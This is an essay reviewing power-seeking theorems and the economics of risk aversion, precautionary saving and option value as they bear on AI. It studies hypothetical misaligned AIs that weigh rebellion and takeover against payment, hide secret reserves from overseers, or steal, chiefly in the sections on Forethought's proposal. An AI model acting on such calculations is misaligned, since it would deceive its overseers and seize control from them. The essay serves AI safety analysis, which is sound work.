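Real agents seldom find the best policy, but the counting argument can still apply when they don't. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli model decision-making as a procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. They call the procedure retargetable if, whenever a setting leads to an outcome in the smaller set, swapping some labels in that setting leads to an outcome in the larger set. If n different swaps always do this and never produce the same new setting twice, at least n times as many settings lead to outcomes in the larger set as in the smaller one.

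At the fork, n is 3, which again gives 75%. Turner and colleagues had proved only that at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown in their original test environment. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* raises that share to at least three quarters. It also suggests that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

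Many different procedures pass the test. A driver who picks a village at random turns right three times in four. So does a driver who always goes to the *worst* village, since the worst of the four is on the right in 18 of the 24 arrangements. These drivers get nothing out of having more options. They usually turn right because most of the villages are there, so we can't conclude from the count alone that power is useful to the agent. The theorem doesn't apply to a driver who turns left whatever the rewards are, because that driver isn't retargetable.

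Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. A better explorer can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword earns more reward than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will produce agents that seek power for most settings. They exempt agents whose goals match people's interests, and are less worried by procedures that are retargetable only over immediate actions. As in the earlier theorems, the observer rather than the agent is uncertain about the setting.

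### Resources with no uncertainty at all

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) study resources more directly. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent uses resources to act in the regions, and its actions can produce more resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. The agent knows its utility function and what every action will do, so the model includes no uncertainty.

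Their key idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan that ties up some resources for a while, then returns them all and produces extra. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later generate more than that. If an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere, its best plan always involves extracting resources from that region. Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the result extends to regions the agent does care about, if it can gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose in that region.

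Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe of bits divided into regions. The agent can destroy a one in any region to get a unit of energy, and can spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. If ones are worth 1 point each in the first region and 3 in the second, destroying a one in the first to make one in the second gains 2 points. The agent does this until it runs out of ones in the first region or zeros in the second.

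This tendency to gather resources comes from assuming that the agent can always use more and that having more never removes an option. Neither assumption depends on the agent being uncertain about its goal, and an agent like this resembles one that wants as many paperclips as possible. Taking resources by force can use up more resources than trading for them, and in that case the agent trades.

Thorstad objects that the designers choose how much each region matters to the agent. If they gave the region where people live a large weight, resources would flow into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could reply that their agent would still fill a highly valued region with ones and burn whatever is left over, which may not be what the people there wanted. A large weight therefore protects people only if the agent measures the right thing, so the danger comes from a badly specified goal.

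### When can we say that one position gives more power?

Tarsney drops most of the assumptions about rewards and states. An agent works through a finite decision tree, and each plan it could follow gives it a gamble, meaning a probability for each final outcome. The more gambles it can choose from, the more power it has. Tarsney makes this precise in four ways and asks which of two positions, A or B, an agent with randomly drawn utilities would choose.

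| Sense of power | A gives more power than B if | A random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every gamble that B offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A also extends B's gambles in every direction | is almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

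The random agent knows its own utilities and is sure they won't change, so again only the observer doesn't know the goal. Tarsney requires only that the random draw of utilities favours no outcome over any other, rules out no pattern, and almost never makes every outcome equally good.

Survival is an example of inclusion, because a surviving agent can usually get the same result as a destroyed one by choosing to do nothing. Free information is another, because the agent can always ignore it. An all-purpose resource such as money might come close to interiority, if it improved the agent's chances whatever the agent wanted.

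The fork is a case of permuted inclusion, for which Tarsney's general result guarantees only that the van is at least as likely to turn right as left. The actual probability of turning right is 75%, but in other such cases the corresponding probability is exactly 50%. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two gambles, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Outcome 3 has the same probability in all three gambles, so an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. The extra gamble is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so it doesn't make going down more likely.

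Many positions can't be ranked. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent with a veto can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent with a boost can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. If the agent dislikes only one outcome (valuing it at 0 and the others at 1), the veto gives it an expected value of 1 and the boost about 0.92. If it likes only one outcome, the veto gives it about 0.11 and the boost 0.25. Which position looks more powerful therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

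Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Any single-number measure of power, including POWER, must therefore either rely on further assumptions about how agents get their goals or sometimes make the wrong prediction.

Gallow has a different objection to such definitions. If "power" means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is only trivially useful, as free birthday candles are. Tarsney answers that the results also show what agents would give up for power. An agent that could gain power in the sense of interiority would accept at least a small risk of something bad to get it. This is a substantive prediction about behaviour, although real choices seldom extend an agent's options in every direction without closing any off.

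### Random desires and two acts

Gallow starts from similar ignorance about what an agent called Sia wants, and finds much less power-seeking. Sia knows her own desires, but an observer doesn't. The observer's probabilities for how much she values each possible world have the same average for every world, are symmetric around that average, and are independent between worlds. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between any two.

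The 75% at the fork is consistent with this because the driver makes a second choice at the end of the right road. Suppose instead that a policeman there sends the van to one of the three villages at random. The right road is then worth the average of three values, which is as likely to be below the value of the left-hand village as above it, so an informed driver turns right only half the time.

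With three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. The value of an act with a certain result depends on a single draw, which may be very high or very low. An act with many possible results averages several draws, so its value tends to lie near the middle. Certain acts are therefore more often the best and more often the worst. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ P²), where the P's are the probabilities of its possible results. That gives 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a fair coin and about 0.58 for an even three-way lottery. If Sia chooses between three such acts with no results in common, she picks the certain one about 38% of the time, the coin about 32% and the lottery about 30%. Gallow's illustration gives 38%, 33% and 29%.

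Sia also favours acts that leave her more choices later. If she can either take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow, she takes today's prize only if she likes it better than all the others, so there is a 90% chance that she waits. Gallow shows that the bias holds whether Sia commits to the best overall plan at the start or expects to reconsider at each step, though its size may differ.

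Gallow denies that either bias amounts to seeking resources or survival. If Sia made herself more intelligent, she could leave more to chance, because she can't predict what she would do afterwards. Getting rid of people might leave her with fewer choices, since dealing with them requires many decisions. Having more possible choices also doesn't guarantee that she will get to make them. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with roulette, so if Sia's desires are random, she will probably play.

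The roulette example shows persuasively that having options is not the same as surviving, but it also shows how odd random desires are. Sia plays because she may happen to prefer a world where she survives three rounds and then stops over one where she stops now. If she cared only about being alive at the end, she would take the safe option.

Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney is about whether an agent may care how it reaches an outcome. If it may, then "being rich after robbing a bank" and "being rich after working" are different outcomes, and no outcome can follow more than one act. Inclusion and interiority then never rank two acts, and only their permuted versions can. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such, and that this rules out any near-certain prediction. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent should think an attraction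 to power just as likely as an aversion, so the weaker tendencies might still hold.

### How ignorant is the observer?

Thorstad's most important objection to the counting theorems starts from the fact that anyone who builds a machine knows something about its goal. The count is irrelevant to the agent, because it acts on its actual beliefs about its reward, which already include any doubts it has. For an outside observer, the count predicts the agent's behaviour only if the agent could easily have had one of the rearranged reward functions instead.

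In Thorstad's example, someone meets an old lady who needs help crossing the road and could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values a decent person gives these four options would rank a crime highest. Adding more crimes to the list increases that share without making the person more dangerous. Turner and colleagues likewise acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

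Suppose the bystander at the fork learns that the van's regular customer lives in the left-hand village, and is now 90% sure that the van is going there. If the bystander still has no idea where the van is going in the other 10% of cases, the chance of a right turn in those cases is still 75%, so the overall chance falls from 75% to 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%.

Tarsney replies that the tendency is still a worry unless designers are extremely confident that they have trained it out. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, and 7.5% would still be far too high if the right road led to disaster. This is a good reply, but the risk now depends on how reliably people can give machines the goals they intend, and Tarsney says it isn't clear how hard that will be.

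Thorstad is optimistic about it, partly because language models understand moral reasons well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and explained why. This is stronger evidence that the model knows the right answer than of what a system would do when working towards a goal for a long time without being asked the moral question.

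Thorstad also argues that the same counting argument can favour harmless behaviour. The example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so most reward functions favour going in. Either designers can make agents harmless by building them a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

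Counting states is a poor guide when the agent doesn't care about the differences between them. If the three right-hand villages are always worth the same as one another, the right road offers only one draw. The bystander's odds fall to 50%, and the driver waiting for the call won't pay any toll. A defender of the theorems could say that Dreamland's states are all alike to any realistic agent, while the outside world differs in ways that matter to it. I think that's right, but the observer then has to know which differences the agent cares about before counting its options, and so can't predict its behaviour without knowing anything about its goals.

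Thorstad's point about scale also still holds, since wanting some options falls far short of disempowering humanity. Tarsney's best answer concerns an agent that could get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power avoids most of the problems of ranking because it includes both a veto and a boost. Most goals would make it tempting, unless pursuing it had serious drawbacks or the agent could already expect a very good result without it. Tarsney thinks the theory predicts much less about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and pursuing it means taking great risks and giving up things like a quiet private life.

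## Does risk make an agent save more or gamble less?

Seizing power usually means risking what one already has, so an agent that dislikes risk has a reason not to try. But people who dislike risk also save money for bad times, which is a mild form of acquisition. Economists have worked out when disliking risk goes along with saving more.

An agent whose utility depends on how much it can spend is risk averse if each extra unit of spending adds less utility than the one before. For a machine, spending can mean using up resources on its goal. With logarithmic utility, u(c) = ln c, an even chance of 50 or 150 is worth the same to the agent as a certain 86.6. The gamble averages 100, so the agent would give up as much as 13.4 to get that average for certain. It dislikes the gamble because losing 50 lowers its utility more than gaining 50 raises it.

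### Three agents with the same dislike of risk

The usual measure of risk aversion is −u″/u′, the proportional rate at which the value of an extra unit of spending falls as spending rises. The three agents below all have a risk aversion of 0.01 when they have 100 to spend. Each has an income of 100 now and 100 later, with no interest and no discounting, so each spends all its income in each period and saves nothing. Then the later income becomes 50 or 150 with equal chance.

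| Utility of spending c | Risk aversion at 100 | Prudence at 100 | Saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: ln c | 0.01 | 0.02 | 11.2 |
| Exponential: 1 − e^(−0.01c) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.0 |
| Quadratic: c − c²/400 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

An agent saves until one more unit is worth as much to it now as later. For the logarithmic agent, a unit is worth 1/c. Before it saves anything, that is 0.0100 now and either 1/50 or 1/150 later, which averages 0.0133. So it saves, and the two values are equal once it has saved 11.2 units. For the quadratic agent, a unit is worth 1 − c/200, which is 0.5 now and either 0.75 or 0.25 later. The average is still 0.5, so it has no reason to save, even though it dislikes the risk and would give up 11.8 units to remove it.

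They differ in the third derivative of utility. As spending rises, the value of an extra unit falls in a straight line for the quadratic agent and along a flattening curve for the other two. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, and Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, traced extra saving under uncertain income to this kind of curve. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, named the property prudence, to suggest "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself", and measured it by −u‴/u″.

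Kimball also showed that a small risk to later income cuts today's spending by about as much as a sure loss equal to half the agent's prudence times the variance of that income. The logarithmic agent expects to spend 111.2 later. Its prudence at that level is 0.018 and the variance is 2,500, so the risk has the same effect as a sure loss of 22.5. The agent spreads that loss over two periods, so it spends 11.2 less today.

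An agent whose risk aversion falls as it gets richer is always more prudent than it is risk averse. Sandmo, following earlier economists, thinks people become less risk averse as they get richer, since the rich would pay less to insure against a given loss. If so, an ordinary risk-averse agent will turn down a fair bet of 50 and will also build a reserve if it is forced to take the bet.

A risk-averse agent in this example saves at most 25, however much it dislikes risk, because saving 25 leaves it 75 to spend now and at least 75 later. Larger risks, or a long series of them, would justify saving more.

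### When the savings are at risk

Sandmo distinguishes risk to income from risk to savings to reconcile two remarks that seem to conflict. Alfred Marshall blamed the thriftlessness of early times on insecurity, because peasants who saw a neighbour's store taken by force learned to enjoy what they had instead of saving it. Kenneth Boulding expected a man with an uncertain job to save more than a man with a safe one. Boulding's worker faces a risk to his income, and savings are a safe buffer against it. Marshall's peasant faces a risk to the savings themselves, so he has more to lose the more he stores.

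Risk to savings gives an agent a reason to save less, because saving becomes less attractive, and a reason to save more, because the future could be very poor. The net effect depends on relative risk aversion, −c × u″/u′, which measures dislike of gambles on a given percentage of what the agent has. Sandmo shows that when relative risk aversion is constant, a riskier return increases saving if that constant is above 1, reduces saving if it is below 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1971) treat the problem more generally in *Increasing risk II*.

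Suppose an agent has 200 now and no later income. If savings keep their value, it saves 100. The last column below shows how its choice changes if each unit saved turns into 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The middle column shows the response to the risky income in the earlier example.

| Agent | Change in saving, risky income | Change in saving, risky return |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk aversion ½ | +8.9 | −3.5 |
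| Relative risk aversion 1 (logarithmic) | +11.2 | 0 |
| Relative risk aversion 2 | +14.8 | +7.2 |
| Quadratic | 0 | −11.1 |

The logarithmic agent doesn't react to the risky return because two effects cancel. When a saved unit shrinks to half, it buys half as much, but the agent is also poorer, so each thing it buys is worth twice as much to it.

Estimates of how much people save as a precaution vary widely. *How Important is Precautionary Saving?* (1998) used a long-running survey of American households to estimate how wealth varies with income uncertainty, then simulated what the households would own if they all faced as little uncertainty as the safest group. It attributed between 39% and 46% of their wealth to differences in uncertainty. Hurst, Kennickell and colleagues, in *Precautionary Savings and the Importance of Business Owners*, used the same survey and put the figure below 10%,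 both for business owners and for everyone else. They found that pooling the two groups inflates the estimate. The lower figure looks more reliable. Sandmo had warned decades earlier about comparing the self-employed with other people, because a self-employed person's future income depends partly on how much they save, so their behaviour tests the response to a risky return.

### More risk, more gambling

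A risk-averse agent can bet more when a bet gets riskier. *Risk and choice* (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) gives an example. An investor has 2 units of wealth. She values each unit up to the third at 1 and each further unit at 0.3. She can buy an asset that doubles with probability 60%, stays the same with probability 20% and becomes worthless with probability 20%. She invests 1 unit, because doubling it brings her to exactly 3. A riskier asset with the same average return gains 150% with probability 30%, gains 50% with probability 35%, loses a sixth of its value with probability 15% and becomes worthless with probability 20%. If offered this asset instead, she invests both units, because a 50% gain then brings her to 3.

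An agent may also gamble because someone else bears the losses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an AI that trades to optimise returns and isn't liable for any debts at the end. Suppose it has 10 left and can make an even bet of 50. Its owner breaks even on average, but the agent ends with 60 or 0, an average of 30. Even the logarithmic agent would take such a bet if it started with little enough and was sure to keep something after a loss.

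### Paying to prevent a loss

An agent can also spend resources to make a loss smaller or less likely. In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called the first self-insurance, such as a sprinkler that limits fire damage, and the second self-protection, such as a burglar alarm that deters thieves. A more risk-averse agent buys more self-insurance, but Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1984) that it does not necessarily buy more self-protection.

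Suppose an agent with 100 might lose 50, and can pay 5 to lower the chance of the loss by ten percentage points. The payment breaks even on average. If the chance falls from 20% to 10%, both the quadratic and the logarithmic agent pay. If it falls from 90% to 80%, both refuse, because the loss will probably happen anyway, and paying would then leave them with 45 instead of 50 when they need money most.

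If paying 5 cuts the chance of loss from 50% to 40%, the quadratic agent pays and the prudent logarithmic agent refuses, because prudence favours keeping the 5 as a reserve. Gollier and colleagues report a similar general result: if a risk-neutral agent would choose to bring the chance of loss to one half, every prudent agent spends less on prevention. The puzzle remains when agents can also save. Hofmann finds in *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving* that greater risk aversion still raises self-protection only if the loss is unlikely enough.

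None of this would restrain the tank-filling agent with the unreliable gauge. Its goal is worth either 1 or 0, so it has no utility curve to adjust.

### Paying a machine not to rebel

Several recent proposals would use risk aversion to keep AI systems from seizing control. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that wants paperclips, contrary to its developers' intentions, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to secure its cooperation.

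Forethought suggests training AIs towards the exponential utility function in the first table, with c replaced by the AI's wealth w in dollars, including the present value of its future pay:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Such an AI prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its utility never rises above 1, and $394 already gives it 0.98, so the rest of the universe adds almost nothing. Suppose it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, and that it ends up with nothing if they don't pay or if its rebellion fails. It cooperates for a payment x if

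0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds once x reaches about $394. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. If the AI trusts the promise at 90%, about $81 is enough.

If the AI thinks rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay, no sum is enough to dissuade it. Forethought accepts this, and aims the proposal at earlier AIs that could help make the most powerful ones safe. Too much risk aversion can also lead an AI to steal. With this utility function, raising the coefficient of risk aversion from 0.01 to about 0.07 makes the AI prefer stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success to working for a 51% chance of $394.

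### Would it hoard?

The exponential agent is prudent and saved 6.0 in the first example. If its income were 1,000 in each period, with the same risk of 50 either way, it would still save 6.0, while the logarithmic agent's saving would fall to 1.2. Forethought likes exponential utility partly because an AI with it wouldn't become more willing to gamble as it got richer. For the same reason, the AI's wish for a reserve wouldn't fade.

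Forethought considers the worry that AIs might save their pay and gradually take control. It replies that the pay is tiny, that people would probably shut down an AI that used its money suspiciously, and that such an AI would be extremely reluctant to invest. For example, if shares return 6% more than cash on average, with normally distributed returns and a standard deviation of 20%, the AI puts 0.06/(0.01 × 0.2²) = $150 into shares whether it owns a thousand dollars or a million, so it would find it hard to gain control by investing.

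A secret reserve is more worrying. Suppose an AI has a 51% chance of being paid $394 and can also hide $20, which it will keep whether or not the payment comes. If people discover the hoard, it gets nothing. A risk-neutral AI hides the money only if the chance of discovery is below about 9%. The risk-averse AI hides it at any chance below about 15%, because the $20 is worth most to it if the payment never arrives. If the chance of payment is 90%, the risk-neutral AI accepts a chance of discovery up to about 5%, but the risk-averse AI accepts only about 2%. Risk aversion therefore makes this AI more willing to hoard when payment is doubtful, but less willing when payment is likely. This means Forethought's advice to actually pay AIs, and to build up a long record of doing so, matters for hoarding as well as for rebellion.

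Control of the world could also serve as insurance. The AI's small purchases might change which people are born and what they do, with large and unpredictable effects on the number of paperclips, and a successful takeover would protect it from those effects. Forethought calculates that this barely changes the necessary payment. When a takeover would yield 1,000 paperclips, the payment rises from enough for 392.95 paperclips to enough for 393.18. The increase is small because the rebellion has even odds of failing, and failure would leave the AI exposed to the same unpredictable effects. This reply is convincing as long as the AI is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a takeover, which the proposal already requires.

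A worse problem is that exponential utility has an upper limit but no lower limit, so very bad outcomes can outweigh everything else. If the AI hates red paperclips as much as it likes blue ones, it would turn down a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought warns that an AI with these preferences about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. The organisation also advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

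### Can training make a model risk averse?

Nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so risk aversion learned from small gambles has to carry over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it choices with astronomically large prizes. It chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time before training. After training, it did so 70% of the time with the best method and 39% with the weakest. That is a large change from training on such small stakes, but even with the best method the model gambled 30% of the time, so its risk aversion would be a poor safeguard if it faced many such choices.

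Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained models on a written description of a character with exponential risk aversion. These models never saw the test's format during training, yet they did about as well as models trained on it. On two of the four models tested, character training also carried over better to unfamiliar cases. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the Forethought proposal, worked on both experiments.

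A commenter on the forum version of *Risk-Averse AIs* worries that the training could carry over too widely and make scheming AIs cautious about everything, including accepting deals. That would defeat the purpose, since an AI that is afraid to reveal its real goals can't be paid to reveal them. The training could also carry over too narrowly, so that a model chooses the safe option in every gamble but still sets resources aside whenever it is unsure it will be paid. A test could detect this only if it gave the model a way to save resources.

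## When does the chance to learn more favour waiting, and when acting?

An AI that doubts whether people will pay it can hide some money, but it can also try to find out. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never loses, on average, by looking at free information before it chooses. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short version of the proof and reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

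Let k be a possible result of looking, P(k) its probability, and EU(A given k) the expected utility of act A once the agent knows k. Then

Choosing now = max over A of Σ P(k) × EU(A given k)

Looking first = Σ P(k) × max over A of EU(A given k)

An agent that looks before it acts can choose the best act for each possible result, while an agent that chooses now must pick one act for all of them. Looking first is at least as good, because the agent can still pick the same act every time, and it is better unless one act is best for every result.

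The pipe-draining machine, for example, starts with even odds that the valve opens a drain or a steam line, and a cold pipe would make it 90% sure of a drain. Suppose opening a drain is worth 10, opening a steam line is worth −20, and leaving the valve alone is worth 0. If the machine can't touch the pipe, it leaves the valve alone, because opening it is worth −5 on average. If it can touch the pipe, it finds it cold half the time, and opening the valve is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The chance to touch the pipe is therefore worth 0.5 × 7 = 3.5.

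Here information makes the machine more likely to open the valve. If steam did less damage, say −5, the machine would open the valve without checking, and touching the pipe would make it leave the valve closed half the time.

The proof holds only under three conditions. First, looking must be free, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, point out means that it takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunities. Second, looking must leave the situation as it was. Skyrms gives a counterexample from a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it's dry because he has already lit it, which means it can't be used again. Third, the agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.

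### Buying information

Information worth 3.5 when free is still worth buying at a price of 3, so the machine has a reason to buy a thermometer or get the building's plans. Tarsney lists information and cognitive enhancement among proposed instrumentally convergent goals, and counts both as ways of gaining power.

Computing power can be valuable for the same reason. Skyrms extends Good's proof to an agent that learns only by thinking. The agent doesn't need to know what it will learn, but it has to trust its own thinking. If it supposes that thinking will leave it 90% sure of a claim, then under that supposition it must already be 90% sure of the claim.

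The value of information has a limit that depends on what is at stake. A perfect test of the valve would be worth 5 to the machine, because the machine would then open a drain half the time and never open a steam line. No combination of tests can be worth more than that. If the machine has already touched the pipe, a second independent test of the same accuracy adds only 0.45.

More danger can make a poor instrument worthless and a good one more attractive. If steam is worth −200, the machine leaves the valve alone even when the pipe feels cold, so it gains nothing by touching the pipe, but a perfect test is still worth 5. An agent that faces terrible risks may therefore put off acting while it tries hard to get better instruments. If the decision concerns most of the world's resources, the limit on what the agent would give up to get them is very high.

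### Waiting to build a factory

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 why the chance to learn just by waiting can favour restraint. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets out their model. An owner can develop a piece of land now, develop it later, or preserve it. Development is irreversible, and nobody will know until later whether it is worthwhile. An owner who preserves the land for now can develop it later only if that proves worthwhile, whereas developing now means accepting the result either way. This freedom has value even to an owner who doesn't mind risk. The OECD stresses that this value requires a chance to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

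Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In the lecture notes *TIØ 1*, Siddiqui (2011) works through their example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will change permanently to either 300 or 100, with equal chance. The interest rate is 10%, so a yearly income of 200 starting next year is worth 2,000 today.

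Building now is worth −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600, so the firm would build under the usual business rule of accepting any project worth more than zero. It could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. There is a 50% chance that the price rises, in which case the firm pays 1,600 a year from now, worth 1,455 today, for an income worth 3,000 today. If the price falls, the firm neither pays nor receives anything. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × (3,000 − 1,455), or about 773.

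The table shows how the choice changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price becomes 300 or 100 | 600 | 773 |
| Price stays at 200 for certain | 600 | 545 |
| Price becomes 350 or 50 | 600 | 1,023 |
| Price becomes 400 or 100 | 1,100 | 1,273 |
| 300 or 100, and the firm can resell the factory for 1,600 next year | 827 | 773 |
| 300 or 100, with a 30% chance that a rival builds first if the firm waits | 600 | 541 |

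Across the first three rows, uncertainty increases while the average price stays the same. The firm builds at once if it is certain of the price and waits if it is unsure. In the fourth row, the good news is better than in the first row, which raises both values by 500 and leaves the advantage of waiting at 173. That advantage depends on how bad the bad news could be, because the firm waits to avoid building a factory it would regret. Siddiqui calls this the bad news principle and credits it to Ben Bernanke.

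The advantage of 173 is Dixit and Pindyck's option value. If the firm waited a year but learned nothing, it would build anyway, and waiting would be worth 545. Learning during the wait is therefore worth 227, which is what environmental economists measure. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that the two measures differ, although Fisher had considered them formally equivalent. The environmental measure gives the value of learning to someone who has already decided to preserve the land, while Dixit and Pindyck's also accounts for the cost of waiting. In the factory example, a year's delay costs about 55, because the firm loses 200 in sales but saves 145 by paying later.

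### Reasons not to wait

If the firm can resell the factory, it has no reason to wait, because it can build now and sell if that turns out to be a mistake. It doesn't need to get all its money back, since building now would be as good as waiting if it could resell the factory for 1,480. This limits how much restraint we can expect from an agent that gathers resources. Land, metal and money are fairly easy to resell or put to another use, so an agent that is unsure what it will need has little reason to delay getting them, though it has more reason to delay using them up.

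Rivals also make waiting less attractive. If the firm thinks there is more than about a 22% chance that someone else will take the opportunity this year, it should build now. An agent that wants widgets to exist has the same reason to hurry if it thinks there is a 30% chance that people will switch it off this year.

Waiting is also useless if the information comes only from acting. Pindyck distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. One is about how much time, effort and material the job will take, which the firm finds out only by doing it. The other is about the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not the firm builds, so it can learn about them by waiting. In Siddiqui's version of the factory, the widget price stays at 200, but next year's construction cost will be either 2,400 or 800. Building now is still worth 600, and waiting is worth 636.

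Suppose a finished power station is worth 2,000. The first stage costs 200 and reveals whether the rest will cost 1,000 or 3,000, which are equally likely. The average total cost is 2,200, so a firm that had to commit itself to the whole project would refuse. But if it can stop after the first stage, starting is worth −200 + 0.5 × (2,000 − 1,000) = 300. Waiting would teach it nothing. If the first stage cost 200 and revealed nothing, the firm would never start. Uncertainty here favours action, as long as the agent can begin with a small step and really would stop after bad news. (Learning algorithms face a similar choice when they decide whether to experiment.)

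A purchase can also keep options open. Suppose the widget firm doesn't own a site and has to buy the only suitable one this year or lose the chance. If the widget price is certain to stay at 200, the site is worth 600 to the firm. If the widget price could become 300 or 100, the site is worth 773, because the firm can buy it now and decide later whether to build. The same uncertainty that makes the firm slower to build also makes it willing to pay more for the site.

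In another of Siddiqui's examples, a power company keeps its options open by building a smaller plant first. It needs 100 megawatts of capacity now and another 100 next year. A large coal plant would cover both for $579 million, including fuel, while two small oil plants would cost $611 million. The price of oil may rise or fall next year. If the company builds one oil plant now and waits until then to choose whichever second plant is cheaper, its expected cost falls to $555 million.

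### Does better science ahead favour restraint today?

An agent that expects to learn more should do less damage in the meantime in some cases but not in others. Larry Epstein showed this in 1980 and gave a general condition for when it should. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich worked out what the condition means for a substance that may turn out to be toxic.

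Their model has two periods. Society consumes an amount c₁ of the substance in the first and c₂ in the second. A fraction δ of the first amount remains toxic. The damage comes only in the second period, and equals x for each unit of the total exposure, δc₁ + c₂. Nobody knows x at first, but researchers will report some evidence about it before society chooses c₂. Society updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises

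u(c₁) + expected value of v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))

where u and v are its utility functions for the two periods, and both show risk aversion. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies with the same beliefs today, one of which expects better research. The comparison therefore concerns only the effect of expecting to learn. A society facing this risk might still consume less than one facing no risk at all.

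Suppose society thinks there is a 50% chance that the damage will be high. Without research, it will still think so next period. With good research, it will think the chance is either 30% or 70%. Epstein's condition concerns the future harm from consuming one more unit today. If that harm is greater on average across 30% and 70% than at 50%, and the same is true of every other such spread of beliefs, better research favours consuming less today. If the harm is smaller on average, better research favours consuming more.

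It can go either way because research has two effects. A society that knows more can adjust its later consumption to the danger, so it expects to be better off, and worries less about what it does now. But its later consumption will also vary more, because it will depend on what the researchers find, and this is a reason to prepare for the worse cases. The strength of the first effect depends on the risk aversion in v, and the strength of the second on the prudence in v, the property that makes people save against an uncertain income. Gollier and colleagues prove that better research reduces consumption today only if

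prudence ≥ 2 × risk aversion

This condition is sufficient if the risk is small, if x has only two possible values, or if v belongs to a family that includes the logarithmic, exponential and quadratic functions. For any function outside that family, better research leads to more consumption today under some risks and less under others.

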